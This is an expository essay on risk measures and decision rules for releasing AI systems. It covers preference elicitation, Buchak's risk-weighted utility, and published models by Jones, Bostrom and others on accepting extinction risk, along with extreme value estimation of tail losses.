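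The worst-value rule can also describe a person's preferences rather than a gap in an adviser's knowledge. Wu and Xu cite a theorem by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, which shows that people value each gamble at its lowest certainty equivalent over a set of utility functions exactly when their preferences satisfy some basic consistency conditions and one substantial axiom. The axiom states that if someone prefers a gamble to a sure amount, they still prefer the gamble after each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. This allows a sure amount to have extra appeal because it is certain, and mixing can only reduce that appeal.

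### How much the answers help

Delage and Li tested their method on an imaginary investor whose true risk measure put 90% of its weight on the mean and 10% on ES at 80%. An adviser who did not know this measure had to divide the investor's money among four stocks, drawn at random from 335 companies in the S&P 500, treating the latest 13 weekly returns as equally likely. The adviser first learned the investor's certainty equivalents for up to 500 random gambles, each made from 13 weekly returns from an earlier decade. Delage and Li repeated the experiment 5,000 times and scored each portfolio by the investor's true measure.

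If the adviser could assume law invariance, about 10 certainty equivalents were enough to come fairly close to the best portfolio. Delage and Li judge that without law invariance, the adviser would have to ask an impractical number of questions. This is because each answer would apply only to the particular weeks when the gamble gains or loses, rather than to every rearrangement of the same payoffs.

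When Delage and Li looked at the return in the week after each choice, the robust portfolios needed fewer answers to match the portfolio chosen with the true measure. They attribute this to errors in the probabilities, since 13 past weeks are a rough guide to the next one and a more accurate measure cannot correct for that. The robust portfolios were also more cautious in the worst 20% of cases than those chosen with the true measure, as expected from a method that assumes the worst about whatever it has not learned.

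These results are encouraging for ordinary investments, but they do not carry over to a release with a 1% chance of disaster. In a gamble with 13 equally likely outcomes, the worst outcome has a probability of 7.7%. The worst 5% and the worst 1% of cases both lie entirely within that outcome, so ES at 95% and ES at 99% give identical scores to every such gamble. Asking more of these questions cannot distinguish the two measures, but the distinction matters in the release example, where minimax regret depends on whether the family includes ES at 99%.

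A question about a rarer loss can separate ES at 99% from the other three measures. Suppose a developer is offered a 98% chance of gaining 100 and a 2% chance of losing 100. The gamble is worth 20 under ES at 95%, more under the mean and ES at 80%, and −100 under ES at 99%. If the developer accepts, ES at 99% is ruled out, and staged release has the smallest maximum regret across the remaining three measures. If the developer refuses, only ES at 99% remains, and the developer should withhold. If the family also includes every weighted average of the four measures, accepting the gamble still limits the largest regret of staged release to about 41, well below the 84.8 for withholding.

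The best reply to the objection that the family decides the result is that analysts don't have to invent a family if they can derive one from the developer's answers. But those answers are only as good as the developer's grasp of a 2% chance, and answers about a 1-in-100,000 chance would probably be much less reliable.

The choice of questions matters because people will not answer many. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, warn that long questionnaires are costly and can lower the quality of the answers. Each of their questions asks a person to choose between a sure payoff $y$ and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. If utility runs from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best, preferring the sure payoff shows that $u(y)\ge p$. Instead of picking $y$ at random, as an older method does,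 they pick the payoff at which the utility functions still consistent with the answers differ most. They then set $p$ halfway between the highest and lowest utilities at that payoff, so that either answer halves the gap there. They prove that the set of remaining functions shrinks to the true utility function as the number of questions grows, and say that the random method lacks this guarantee.

A developer facing a single decision can do better than repeated halving by choosing a question that bears on that decision. On a scale from −1000 to 100, any increasing concave utility function puts $u(0)$ between 0.909 and 1. Suppose the developer is asked whether it would take a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of −1000 rather than a certain 0. If it refuses, it must also refuse full release, which has the same chance of disaster and a worse result in the mediocre outcome. Repeated halving would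 need four refusals to establish this, at probabilities of 95.5%, 97.7%, 98.9% and 99.4%. If it accepts, full release is better than withholding for every remaining utility function except some with $u(0)$ between 0.9896 and 0.99.

People also give contradictory answers. If no measure fits them all, the first linear program has no solution, which shows the analyst that the answers are inconsistent. Delage and Li suggest finding the smallest amount that, added to the preferred gamble in each comparison, makes the answers consistent. If this amount is large, the analyst has good reason to repeat the interview before relying on the result.

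A person's answer may reflect how they treat probabilities as well as losses. Many people give small probabilities more weight than they warrant, so refusing the 2% gamble does not show whether someone dislikes losing 100 or overrates a 2% chance. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) design questions for a decision maker whose value function and probability weights are both unknown. They use cumulative prospect theory, which measures gains and losses from a reference point and weights the probabilities of each separately. Such questions help to describe a person's preferences more accurately, but they do not settle whether a decision ought to follow that person's probability weights.

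### Whether weighting the worst cases is rational

In orthodox expected utility theory, rational people may dislike risk only because each extra unit of payoff is worth less to them than the one before. Lara Buchak, a philosopher, argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that they may also care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread out. She orders the outcomes from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$, and values a gamble $X$ at

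$$\mathrm{REU}(X)=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(X\ge x_i)\big)\,\big(u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

The person is sure of getting at least the worst outcome. Each improvement on that outcome is weighted by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting at least that much and $r$ is a function with $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r$ is convex, as $p^2$ is, improvements that are less than certain get less weight than their probability. Economists call the same formula rank-dependent utility and mostly use it to describe behaviour, but Buchak claims that choosing by it is also rational.

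ES is the special case of her theory with $u(x)=x$ and $r(p)=\max(0,(p-0.95)/0.05)$, so the dispute bears directly on whether ES belongs in the family. Under this $r$, full release has $r(0.99)=0.8$ and $r(0.93)=0$, so its value is −1000 + 0.8 × 1030 = −176. With the same $u$ but $r(p)=p^k$, full release is best for $k$ below about 3.8, staged release for $k$ between about 3.8 and 19.5, and withholding for larger $k$.

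The main objection is that her theory violates the sure-thing principle, under which events that make all options equally good should not affect the choice among them. Suppose a developer scores options with 10% weight on the mean and 90% on ES at 95%. Full release scores −149.9, staged release −5.2 and withholding 0, so the developer withholds. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a rival's system fails first, which leaves the developer with −1000 whatever it has decided. The worst 5% of cases are then −1000 under every option, so ES is the same for all of them and their scores differ only through the mean. The developer now chooses full release, because of an event in which its choice makes no difference. This cannot happen with expected utility, because the rival's failure adds the same amount to every option.

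Buchak replies that the principle assumes what is in dispute. Someone who cares about a gamble's worst case or its spread cares about features of the whole gamble, and comparing options one event at a time leaves those features out. This reply has some force, but it is hard to believe that a rival's possible failure is a reason to stop worrying about one's own.

Critics also point to decisions made in sequence. Suppose the developer will soon learn whether the rival's system has failed. Before the news arrives, it wants to release fully if there was no failure. Once it learns that there was none, it faces the original problem and withholds. Foreseeing this, it would give up as much as 8 to commit to full release beforehand. Yet it could get the same result without that loss by waiting for the news and then releasing fully. R. A. Briggs makes this kind of objection in *Costs of Abandoning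 the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), which shows that people who follow Buchak's theory can adopt a plan that does worse than another available plan in every possible case.

Buchak takes up the usual defence, that a person who foresees their own later choices should pick the best plan they will actually carry out. The plan without the fee was not one of these. She also accepts that people who follow her theory will sometimes turn down free evidence, and in a 2010 paper she defended this by arguing that evidence can mislead. Turning down free evidence seems a serious drawback for a developer, because much of the purpose of a staged release is to learn from it.

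In *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015), Richard Pettigrew tries to keep the preferences Buchak defends without giving up expected utility. He argues that if people dislike exposure to risk, the description of each outcome can include that exposure, so that getting nothing after refusing a safe prize is worse than just getting nothing. Buchak objects that riskiness belongs to the gamble as a whole. A theory that includes it in the outcomes can fit almost any behaviour, and its utilities no longer measure how much a person wants the outcomes themselves.

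Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg question whether the theory does what Buchak designed it to do. In *Risk Writ Large* (2017), they argue that it applies to whole lives, in which every choice comes with much other uncertainty. If we add that uncertainty to the standard examples in one natural way, Buchak's model ranks the riskier gamble higher. The example of the rival's system has the same structure, since a background risk hides the risk that worried the developer.

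A developer that agrees with the critics should remove ES and the spectral measures from the family and keep expected utility. That would avoid the reversals above, but it would not settle the release decision, since exponential utility alone can rank any of the three options first.

### Whose attitude should govern

So far the attitude to risk has been the developer's. If a disaster would mostly harm other people, the relevant attitude is theirs, and the developer's answers to questions about gambles are poor evidence of it.

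Buchak proposes a rule for choosing on someone else's behalf in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). If we know the person's attitude to risk, we should use it. If we do not, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The reason is that people may gamble with their own prospects but need a better justification for gambling with another person's. In practice, the rule resembles the worst-value rule and has the same difficulty, which is that the decision depends on which attitudes count as reasonable. The developer should release fully if the most cautious reasonable attitude is $r(p)=p^3$, but in stages if it is $r(p)=p^5$.

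A release also affects many people with different attitudes. Wu and Xu mention disagreement among stakeholders as one source of an uncertain utility function, and a developer could build the family from the measures of everyone affected. Under the worst-value rule, any one person who prefers withholding to both kinds of release could then veto a release, however much the others stood to gain. Minimax regret would compare one person's loss of 12 with another's loss of 29.2, which assumes that a unit of payoff matters equally to both. Neither rule accounts for how many people hold each view.

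The most cautious choice is sometimes to deploy the system. If it would help diagnose a disease, a cautious patient might think it riskier to go without it.

The table shows the developer's own payoffs, so the developer should check other people's payoffs before asking about their attitudes to risk. Suppose the public receives a tenth of the gains in the good and mediocre outcomes but suffers the whole loss in a disaster. Full release then has a mean of −0.52 for the public, so withholding second-order dominates it and everyone who dislikes risk should oppose it. Staged release has a mean of 4.21, and the public prefers it to withholding up to an ES level of about 70%, compared with 92.7% in the developer's table. If the developer shared more of the gains or paid for the harm, its payoffs would be closer to the public's.

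## How the utility function changes the answer on advanced AI

For the most advanced AI, the worst outcome of a release may be human extinction. In several published models, a decision-maker chooses whether, when or for how long to accept that risk. Most of these models maximise expected utility, so the shape of the utility function largely determines how much risk the decision-maker accepts. But the utility function also determines how much the good outcomes are worth, so replacing it can change those values as well as the attitude to risk. Only a change in the attitude to risk tests whether the decision is robust to the choice of risk measure.

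### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate $g$ but causes extinction with probability $\delta$ in each year of use. After $T$ years, consumption per person has risen from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and humanity has survived with probability $e^{-\delta T}$. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the new amount forever. Death has a utility of zero. A planner chooses $T$ to maximise

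$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT}).$$

The size of the population and the discount rate only multiply this expression by a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the amounts Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. These amounts imply that a year of life is worth about \$250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person, so $v$ starts at 6. The planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for $v$ to reach $g/\delta$.

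For $u$, Jones adds a constant $\bar u$, which makes life better than death, to the utility function with constant relative risk aversion $\eta$ from the release example. With today's consumption set to 1, the starting value of $v=6$ requires $\bar u=6$ for log utility and $\bar u=7$ for $\eta=2$. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, $v$ must rise to 10. Under log utility, $v=6+\ln c$, so $\ln c$ must reach 4, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is $1-e^{-0.4}$, or 33%. With $\eta=2$, $v=7c-1$, so consumption only has to reach 11/7 of today's level, which takes 4.5 years.

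| $\eta$ | Growth in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction | Utility today | Highest possible utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | 6 | none |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4.4% | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2.4% | 6 | 6.5 |

These figures match those in the paper after rounding. The last column explains the large drop between the first two rows. With $\eta=2$, even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7, so no increase in consumption could justify a chance of extinction above one in seven. Log utility has no upper limit, so a large enough increase in consumption can make up for almost any risk.

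However, $\eta$ does not affect whether the planner uses the AI at all. The planner starts if $\delta$ is less than $g/6$, or about 1.67% a year. At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner never starts under any of the three utility functions. Jones made up the risk figures of 1% and 2% to illustrate the model, and experts' estimates differ by much more than these two figures do.

Log utility also has the strange consequence that safety work can make extinction more likely overall. If it halves the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total chance of extinction rises from 33% to 50%. With $\eta=2$, the same improvement extends use to 11 years and raises the total chance only from 4.4% to 5.3%.

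People with the same utility function can also disagree because their incomes differ. With $\eta=2$, someone who consumes half the average has a $v$ of 2.5. At a yearly risk of 2%, this person would want to run the AI for about five years, while someone with average consumption would not want to start it.

### If AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones lets the AI reduce ordinary mortality. Extinction is now a single risk at the moment of adoption, and the planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone who will ever live. Let $d$ be the rate of time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. For $\eta>1$, welfare is proportional to

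$$W=\frac{\bar u}{d}+\frac{1}{(1-\eta)\,(d+(\eta-1)g)},$$

and the planner adopts the AI if the risk of extinction is below $1-W_{\text{without}}/W_{\text{with}}$.

Without AI, growth is 2% and 1% of people die each year, and Jones sets the other two terms so that $d$ is 2%. With $\eta=2$, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. Growth of 10% raises it to 341.7, which justifies a risk of at most 4.9%. If AI also halves mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, welfare is 458 and the highest acceptable risk is 29%. The table adds a case, calculated from the same formula, in which AI lowers mortality but leaves growth at 2%.

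| $\eta$ | Faster growth only | Lower mortality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

If the benefit is longer life, the choice of $\eta$ hardly affects the decision. At a 20% risk of extinction, all three utility functions favour adoption, and at 30% all three oppose it. Extra consumption is worth much less when $\eta$ is high, but an extra year of life at today's standard of living has a utility of 6 in every row. People who disagree about $\eta$ could therefore agree on whether to adopt an AI that mainly cures diseases.

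With $\eta=2$, even an AI that delivered infinite consumption immediately would justify a risk of only 7.1%, or 30.4% if it also halved mortality. Giving future people more weight, by lowering time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, reduces the first figure to 3.1% and raises the second to 91.2%. The second figure rises because the birth rate stays constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts all the additional people. These large differences come from a change in values and do not test the risk measure.

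### Changing only the attitude to risk

To test the risk measure in Jones's first model, we can keep the utility function and replace the expectation with Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. With $r(p)=p^k$, and extinction at a utility of zero, the planner maximises

$$\left(e^{-\delta T}\right)^k u(c)=e^{-k\delta T}u(c).$$

This has the same effect as multiplying the yearly risk by $k$.

| $k$ | Years of use, log utility | Years of use, $\eta=2$ |
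|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.67 or more | 0 | 0 |

The decision to start depends on $k$, though not on $\eta$. A planner who applies ES to utility gives the first small chance of extinction a weight of $1/(1-p)$ and will start only if $p$ is below 40%. At $p = 95\%$, the planner would start only if the yearly risk were below about 0.08%. Someone who varied only $\eta$ would wrongly conclude that the decision to start is robust to the attitude to risk.

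The planner must also decide whether to apply the risk measure to each person's chances of survival or to the total number of survivors. Jones notes that in his model, the certain death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person faces the same danger in both cases. Many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and a risk measure applied to the total number of survivors can reflect this. With $k=2$, the certain loss of a tenth of the population leaves a value of 0.9, while the 10% chance of extinction has a value of 0.9², or 0.81. If the planner applies the same rule to each person's chances separately, the two remain equivalent.

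### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

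$$(1-x)\times1400>40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below 97.1%. If successful superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 33.3%.

The 97% figure assumes that the 1,400th year of life is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that the utility of a life of $y$ years is proportional to $y^{1-\eta}$. If we treat the two life expectancies as certain lifespans, the limits are as follows:

| $\eta$, for years of life | Highest acceptable chance that everyone dies |
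|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% |
| 0.26 | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 83.1% |
| 0.9 | 29.9% |

When $\eta$ is 1 or more, an immediate death has a utility of minus infinity, and no chance of it is acceptable.

A person who values every year equally but uses $r(p)=p^2$ also has a limit of 83.1%. In general, $k=1/(1-\eta)$ gives the same limit as $\eta$, so we cannot tell from someone's choices between launching now and never launching whether they dislike risk or think later years are worth less. Choices without risk can be used to distinguish the two. For example, someone who thinks later years are worth less would rather add ten years to a life of 30 years than to one of 1,390.

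Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let $m_0=1/40$ be the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1=1/1400$ the rate after a successful launch, and $P(t)=p_0e^{-ht}$ the chance that a launch at time $t$ kills everyone. Expected years of life are

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\frac{1-P(t)}{m_1}.$$

The first term counts the years lived before launch, and the second counts those after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the danger has fallen to

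$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+h}.$$

If the danger falls by 10% a year, $h$ is 0.105 and $P^*$ is 18.6%. A danger that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to this level.

Bostrom adds three changes to this model, one after another. He discounts future years at 3%, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and applies a concave utility function with $\eta=0.26$ to total discounted, quality-adjusted years. The table gives the best delay for three combinations of initial danger and safety progress:

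| Model | 20% danger, falling 10% a year | 50% danger, falling 10% a year | 80% danger, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| With better life after launch | none | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| With concave utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Only the last row changes the attitude to risk, and even there the concave function could mean that later years are worth less. It delays the launch by between one and five years, while discounting alone adds more than 60 years in the last column. (The formula gives 31.4 years when the initial danger is 95% and falls by 1% a year. Bostrom's table has 14.3, apparently by mistake.)

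The effect of concavity is small partly because $\eta$ is small. Bostrom takes his value from studies of how people value length of life, which suggest a range of 0.15 to 0.35. In the middle column, this range gives delays of 7.7 to 9.0 years. The same model gives a delay of about 13 years for $\eta=1$ and 18 years for $\eta=2$. But the evidence for values around 2 comes mostly from decisions about consumption and does not carry over to length of life. Jones's planner has an $\eta$ of 2 for consumption but, apart from discounting, values every additional year of life equally.

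The last change gives priority to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this would bring the launch forward, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and many cannot wait, but he does not calculate by how much. The priority could instead delay the launch if years beyond about 70 add little to a life, since the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that assumption because superintelligence might restore the health of old people.

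### Why 97% is not a recommendation

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it could be highly misleading to read the first model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. That model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and the later models include other things that people care about. With concave utility and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 20.6%, which is still very large.

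In his later models, he also distinguishes the time before developers can build such a system from a pause between building and releasing it. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly. In one scenario, the system becomes available in five years, and the danger, 50% today, falls by 10% a year until then. It then falls at 70% a year for a few months and at 25% a year for the next year. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, until these rapid gains end. If safety tests give further information, the best plan lets the launch date depend on their results.

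Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date the way the models assume, and an attempt to impose a pause could move development to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban. The models also leave out future generations.

### Counting only existing people

One reader objected in the same discussion that this last omission largely determines the answer, because if only existing people count, and only AI can make them live for centuries, accepting enormous risks follows almost automatically. The reader added that existing people care about what happens after they die, so a model that ignores future generations leaves out part of what existing people want.

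Bostrom replied that he thinks this view may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to examine the parts separately. He does not claim that it is correct or that it is his overall view. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about their current citizens than as if they valued every possible future person equally.

The reply is a good reason to study the model, but the results depend on the assumption just as much. Another reader measured this dependence by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a danger of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from 8 months, when the danger would be 18.6%, to 11 years, when it would be about 6%. People who made this sacrifice would still expect to live about 1,000 years. Concave utility moved these two launch dates by only about a year, so disagreement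 about the date probably depends more on whose interests count than on attitudes to risk.

### When growth pays for safety

In Jones's first model, the AI is dangerous only while it runs, so stopping it ends the risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which Leopold Aschenbrenner later revised with Philip Trammell, the risk instead depends on how advanced technology is and how much society spends on safety. A society that stops developing new technology keeps the dangerous technologies it already has, and any constant yearly risk makes a catastrophe certain in the end.

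A simplified version shows how the utility function matters. Let $A$ be the level of technology and $x$ the share of output that people consume, with the rest going to safety. Consumption is $Ax$, and the yearly risk is $\bar\delta A^\alpha x^\beta$, where $\beta$ is greater than both $\alpha$ and 1. Let $V$ be the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. At the best $x$, the benefit of consuming slightly more equals the cost of the extra risk:

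$$A\,u'(Ax)=\beta\bar\delta A^\alpha x^{\beta-1}V.$$

With constant relative risk aversion, $u'(c)=c^{-\eta}$. Solving for $x$ and treating $V$ as constant, which is reasonable once utility is close to its upper limit, makes the yearly risk proportional to

$$A^{-(\eta-1)(\beta-\alpha)/(\beta+\eta-1)}.$$

If $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$ and $\eta=2$, the exponent is −1/3, so a tenfold improvement in technology cuts the yearly risk by about half. If this risk is now 0.1% and technology improves by 2% a year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 14%. At 4% a year it is about 7%, because the dangerous period is shorter. While society is still too poor to spend anything on safety, $x$ stays at 1, so the risk rises with technology before it falls.

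With log utility, the exponent is zero, so the risk falls only because $V$ keeps growing, and it falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

In Jones's first model, a higher $\eta$ is a reason to stop the AI sooner. In this model, a higher $\eta$ makes growth safer, because richer people gain little from more consumption and prefer to spend on safety. The two models differ on whether the danger ends when development stops, and changing the risk measure cannot settle that. The more optimistic result depends on society choosing the best level of safety spending, and competing developers may not choose that level. The result applies to faster progress in technology generally, and gives less support to speeding up a single technology that could cause extinction the first time someone uses it.

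### Outcomes worse than extinction

In all of these models, extinction is the worst possible outcome, so more caution generally means accepting less risk of it. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that AI might instead leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If such outcomes are possible, more caution can mean accepting a greater risk of extinction.

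Longtermists believe that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most, and many want to reduce the risk of extinction to make a long and happy future more likely. But preventing extinction usually also makes a long and miserable future more likely, though by less. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Richard Pettigrew shows that, with the same probabilities and utilities, expected utility can favour delaying extinction while risk-weighted expected utility favours hastening it. He also argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. He presents the result as a challenge to longtermism and does not recommend hastening extinction.

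A small example shows how the reversal works. Suppose a surviving humanity has an 80% chance of a happy future worth 100 and a 20% chance of a miserable one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 60. With $r(p)=p^k$, its risk-weighted value is

$$-100+200\times0.8^k,$$

which is negative when $k$ is above about 3.1. A planner with $k=2$ would prefer certain survival to certain extinction, and one with $k=4$ would prefer extinction.

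This tests the risk measure directly because the values and probabilities stay the same, unlike when discounting or who counts is changed. But real decisions usually change the chance of extinction only slightly. In this example, a small reduction in that chance makes the future worse when $k$ is above about 2.7 if the chance is already 50%, or above about 11.7 if it is 10%. A planner who believes extinction is unlikely would therefore have to be extremely risk-averse to oppose a small reduction in its probability.

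## Estimating the tail on which every measure relies

The release example has so far assumed that the chance and size of a disaster are known. A developer has to estimate them from test records or past incidents, and every risk measure in the comparison is then calculated from the same estimated distribution. An error in that estimate can bias all the measures in the same direction, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is accurate. The error is usually largest for the rarest losses, on which the cautious measures depend most.

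### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Risk analysts rely mostly on a theorem from the 1970s about losses above a high threshold $u$. For most distributions in common use, the excess over the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution,

$$P(L-u>y\mid L>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

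where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. When $\xi$ is positive, the tail has the Pareto form with tail index $\alpha=1/\xi$. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\beta}$, an exponential tail, and when $\xi$ is negative, losses have an upper limit. An analyst chooses a threshold, estimates $\beta$ and $\xi$ from the losses above it, and multiplies the result by the share of records above the threshold. This gives a probability even for losses larger than any on record.

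Suppose 1,000 test records of full release contain ten disasters, with losses of 520, 550, 590, 640, 700, 780, 880, 1040, 1350 and 2100. If losses above 500 follow an exact Pareto tail, which is the case $\beta=\xi u$, the index that makes these ten losses most probable is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(L_i/u)}=\frac{10}{5.05}=1.98.$$

A Pareto tail with index 2 that starts at 500 has an average loss of 1000. For staged release, a tail with the same index that starts at 150 has an average loss of 300. These averages equal the single disaster losses in the original table, so replacing those losses with the tails leaves the mean and ES at 95% unchanged.

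The threshold must be high enough to keep ordinary losses from influencing the estimate but low enough to leave sufficient losses to fit. Analysts therefore repeat the fit at several thresholds and look for a range in which the estimate stays about the same. Here, a threshold of 700 leaves five losses and gives an index of 2.01, which is reassuring. Analysts also plot the average excess over each threshold, which for a generalised Pareto tail is a straight line that rises if $\xi$ is positive. The ten losses exceed 500 by 415 on average, the five largest exceed 700 by 530, and this rise suggests a heavy tail. With an index of 2, the true averages would be 500 and 700, but small samples often fall short of the true average because most of them lack the very large losses that raise it.

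Neither check removes the uncertainty that comes from having ten records. A 95% confidence interval for the index runs from 0.95 to 3.4, and below 1 the expected loss is infinite. One record can also move the estimate a long way. If the largest loss had been 8400 instead of 2100, the estimate would be 1.55, and without that record it would be 2.49. The consequences for full release are large, even if the chance of disaster stays at 1%:

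| Tail index | Average loss in a disaster | Loss exceeded in one case in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 15,800 |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| 1.1 | 5,500 | 267,000 |

The ten records are consistent with every row. A hundred disasters with the same estimated index would narrow the interval to about 1.6 to 2.4, but at a 1% disaster rate, observing that many would take around 10,000 records.

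### Why VaR and ES can agree without adding evidence

For a Pareto tail with $P(L>x)=(c/x)^\alpha$, VaR is $c(1-p)^{-1/\alpha}$. Averaging it over all levels above $p$ gives

$$\mathrm{ES}_p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_p\qquad(\alpha>1).$$

Expected shortfall (ES) is 1.5 times value at risk (VaR) when the tail index is 3, 3 times when it is 1.5, and 11 times when it is 1.1. A small error in the index therefore matters most when the tail is heavy.

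When two options' tails have the same index, the option with the smaller $c$ has the lower VaR at every level in the tail. Its ES is also lower, because the formula multiplies both options' VaR by the same number. With an index of 2, $c$ is 50 for full release and 10.6 for staged release. At 99.9%, VaR is 1581 for full release and 335 for staged release, and ES is exactly twice VaR for each. An analyst who reports that both VaR and ES favour staged release at this level has made only one comparison, because ES is calculated from VaR and the assumed index. Spectral measures that average ES over levels in the same range would not add an independent comparison either.

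Analysts can build in this agreement unintentionally by estimating one tail index for all the options. Pooling the data this way is reasonable when each option has only a few recorded large losses, but it prevents VaR and ES from ranking the options differently far out in the tail.

Value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) can rank two options differently when the options have different tail indices. Suppose option A has an estimated index of 3 and a 99% VaR of 100, while option B has an estimated index of 1.5 and a 99% VaR of 80. B has the lower VaR, but its ES is 240, compared with 150 for A. If B's true index is 3, its ES is only 120, and B is better on both measures. The developer would therefore learn more from further records of B's large losses than from computing a third measure.

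The match is exact only for a Pareto tail. For a generalised Pareto tail with $\xi$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{ES}_p=\frac{\mathrm{VaR}_p+\beta-\xi u}{1-\xi},$$

and the extra terms can reverse a close ranking near the threshold. They matter less as VaR grows. Levels that lie outside the tail are different again. In the release example, VaR at 95% falls among the mediocre outcomes, so it can disagree with ES at 95% whatever the index.

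### Decisions that a small model error can ruin

A few extreme records change an estimate of VaR much less than an estimate of ES, so some researchers prefer VaR. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo concluded in 2010 that VaR was more robust than coherent measures. Embrechts and colleagues object that such comparisons apply both measures to the same position. Once a regulator or manager has set a measure, people choose positions that do well on it, so in practice VaR and ES apply to different positions.

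Suppose a firm that sells cover against losses must bear an average loss of 6 but can choose how to spread it across cases, with a maximum loss of 100 in any case. To minimise VaR at 95%, it takes a loss of 100 in 5% of cases and 1.05 in the rest. To minimise ES, it takes a loss of 6 in every case. If the probability of losing 100 under the first plan turns out to be 5.1% instead of 5%, that plan's VaR rises from 1.05 to 100.

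| Plan | VaR as modelled | VaR with the error | ES, with or without the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest VaR | 1.05 | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest ES | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first plan has the form that Embrechts and colleagues derive for losses with a fixed cap. Under their conditions, the position that minimises VaR loses the maximum permitted amount in a share $1-p$ of cases and a smaller, constant amount in the rest, so the jump between the two losses falls exactly at the quantile that VaR measures.

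The ES-minimising position can also contain a jump. If buyers pay more than 20 times the expected loss for cover in some rare cases, a firm that minimises ES at 95% will take the maximum loss there too. But ES already counts that loss, so if the true probability of those cases is 3.1% instead of 3%, ES rises by 2% of the gap between the largest loss and the ordinary one, or by at most 2 in this example. When such prices are available, an optimum exists only if losses are capped, because otherwise the firm could keep lowering its ES by selling more cover. Without a cap, minimising VaR has no optimum at any prices, because the firm can always push more of its losses into the worst 5% of cases.

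One remedy is to minimise the worst VaR over all models close to the estimated one. Embrechts and colleagues solve a version of this problem in which the model error moves the underlying risk factor by at most a fixed amount. The best position leaves a margin of that size before the large loss begins, which restores stability. In the example, the firm might reduce the frequency of the loss of 100 to 4.5% of cases, which raises its VaR from 1.05 to 1.57. It would still suffer that loss almost as often as before, so stability under small errors does not show that VaR reflects the size of the worst losses.

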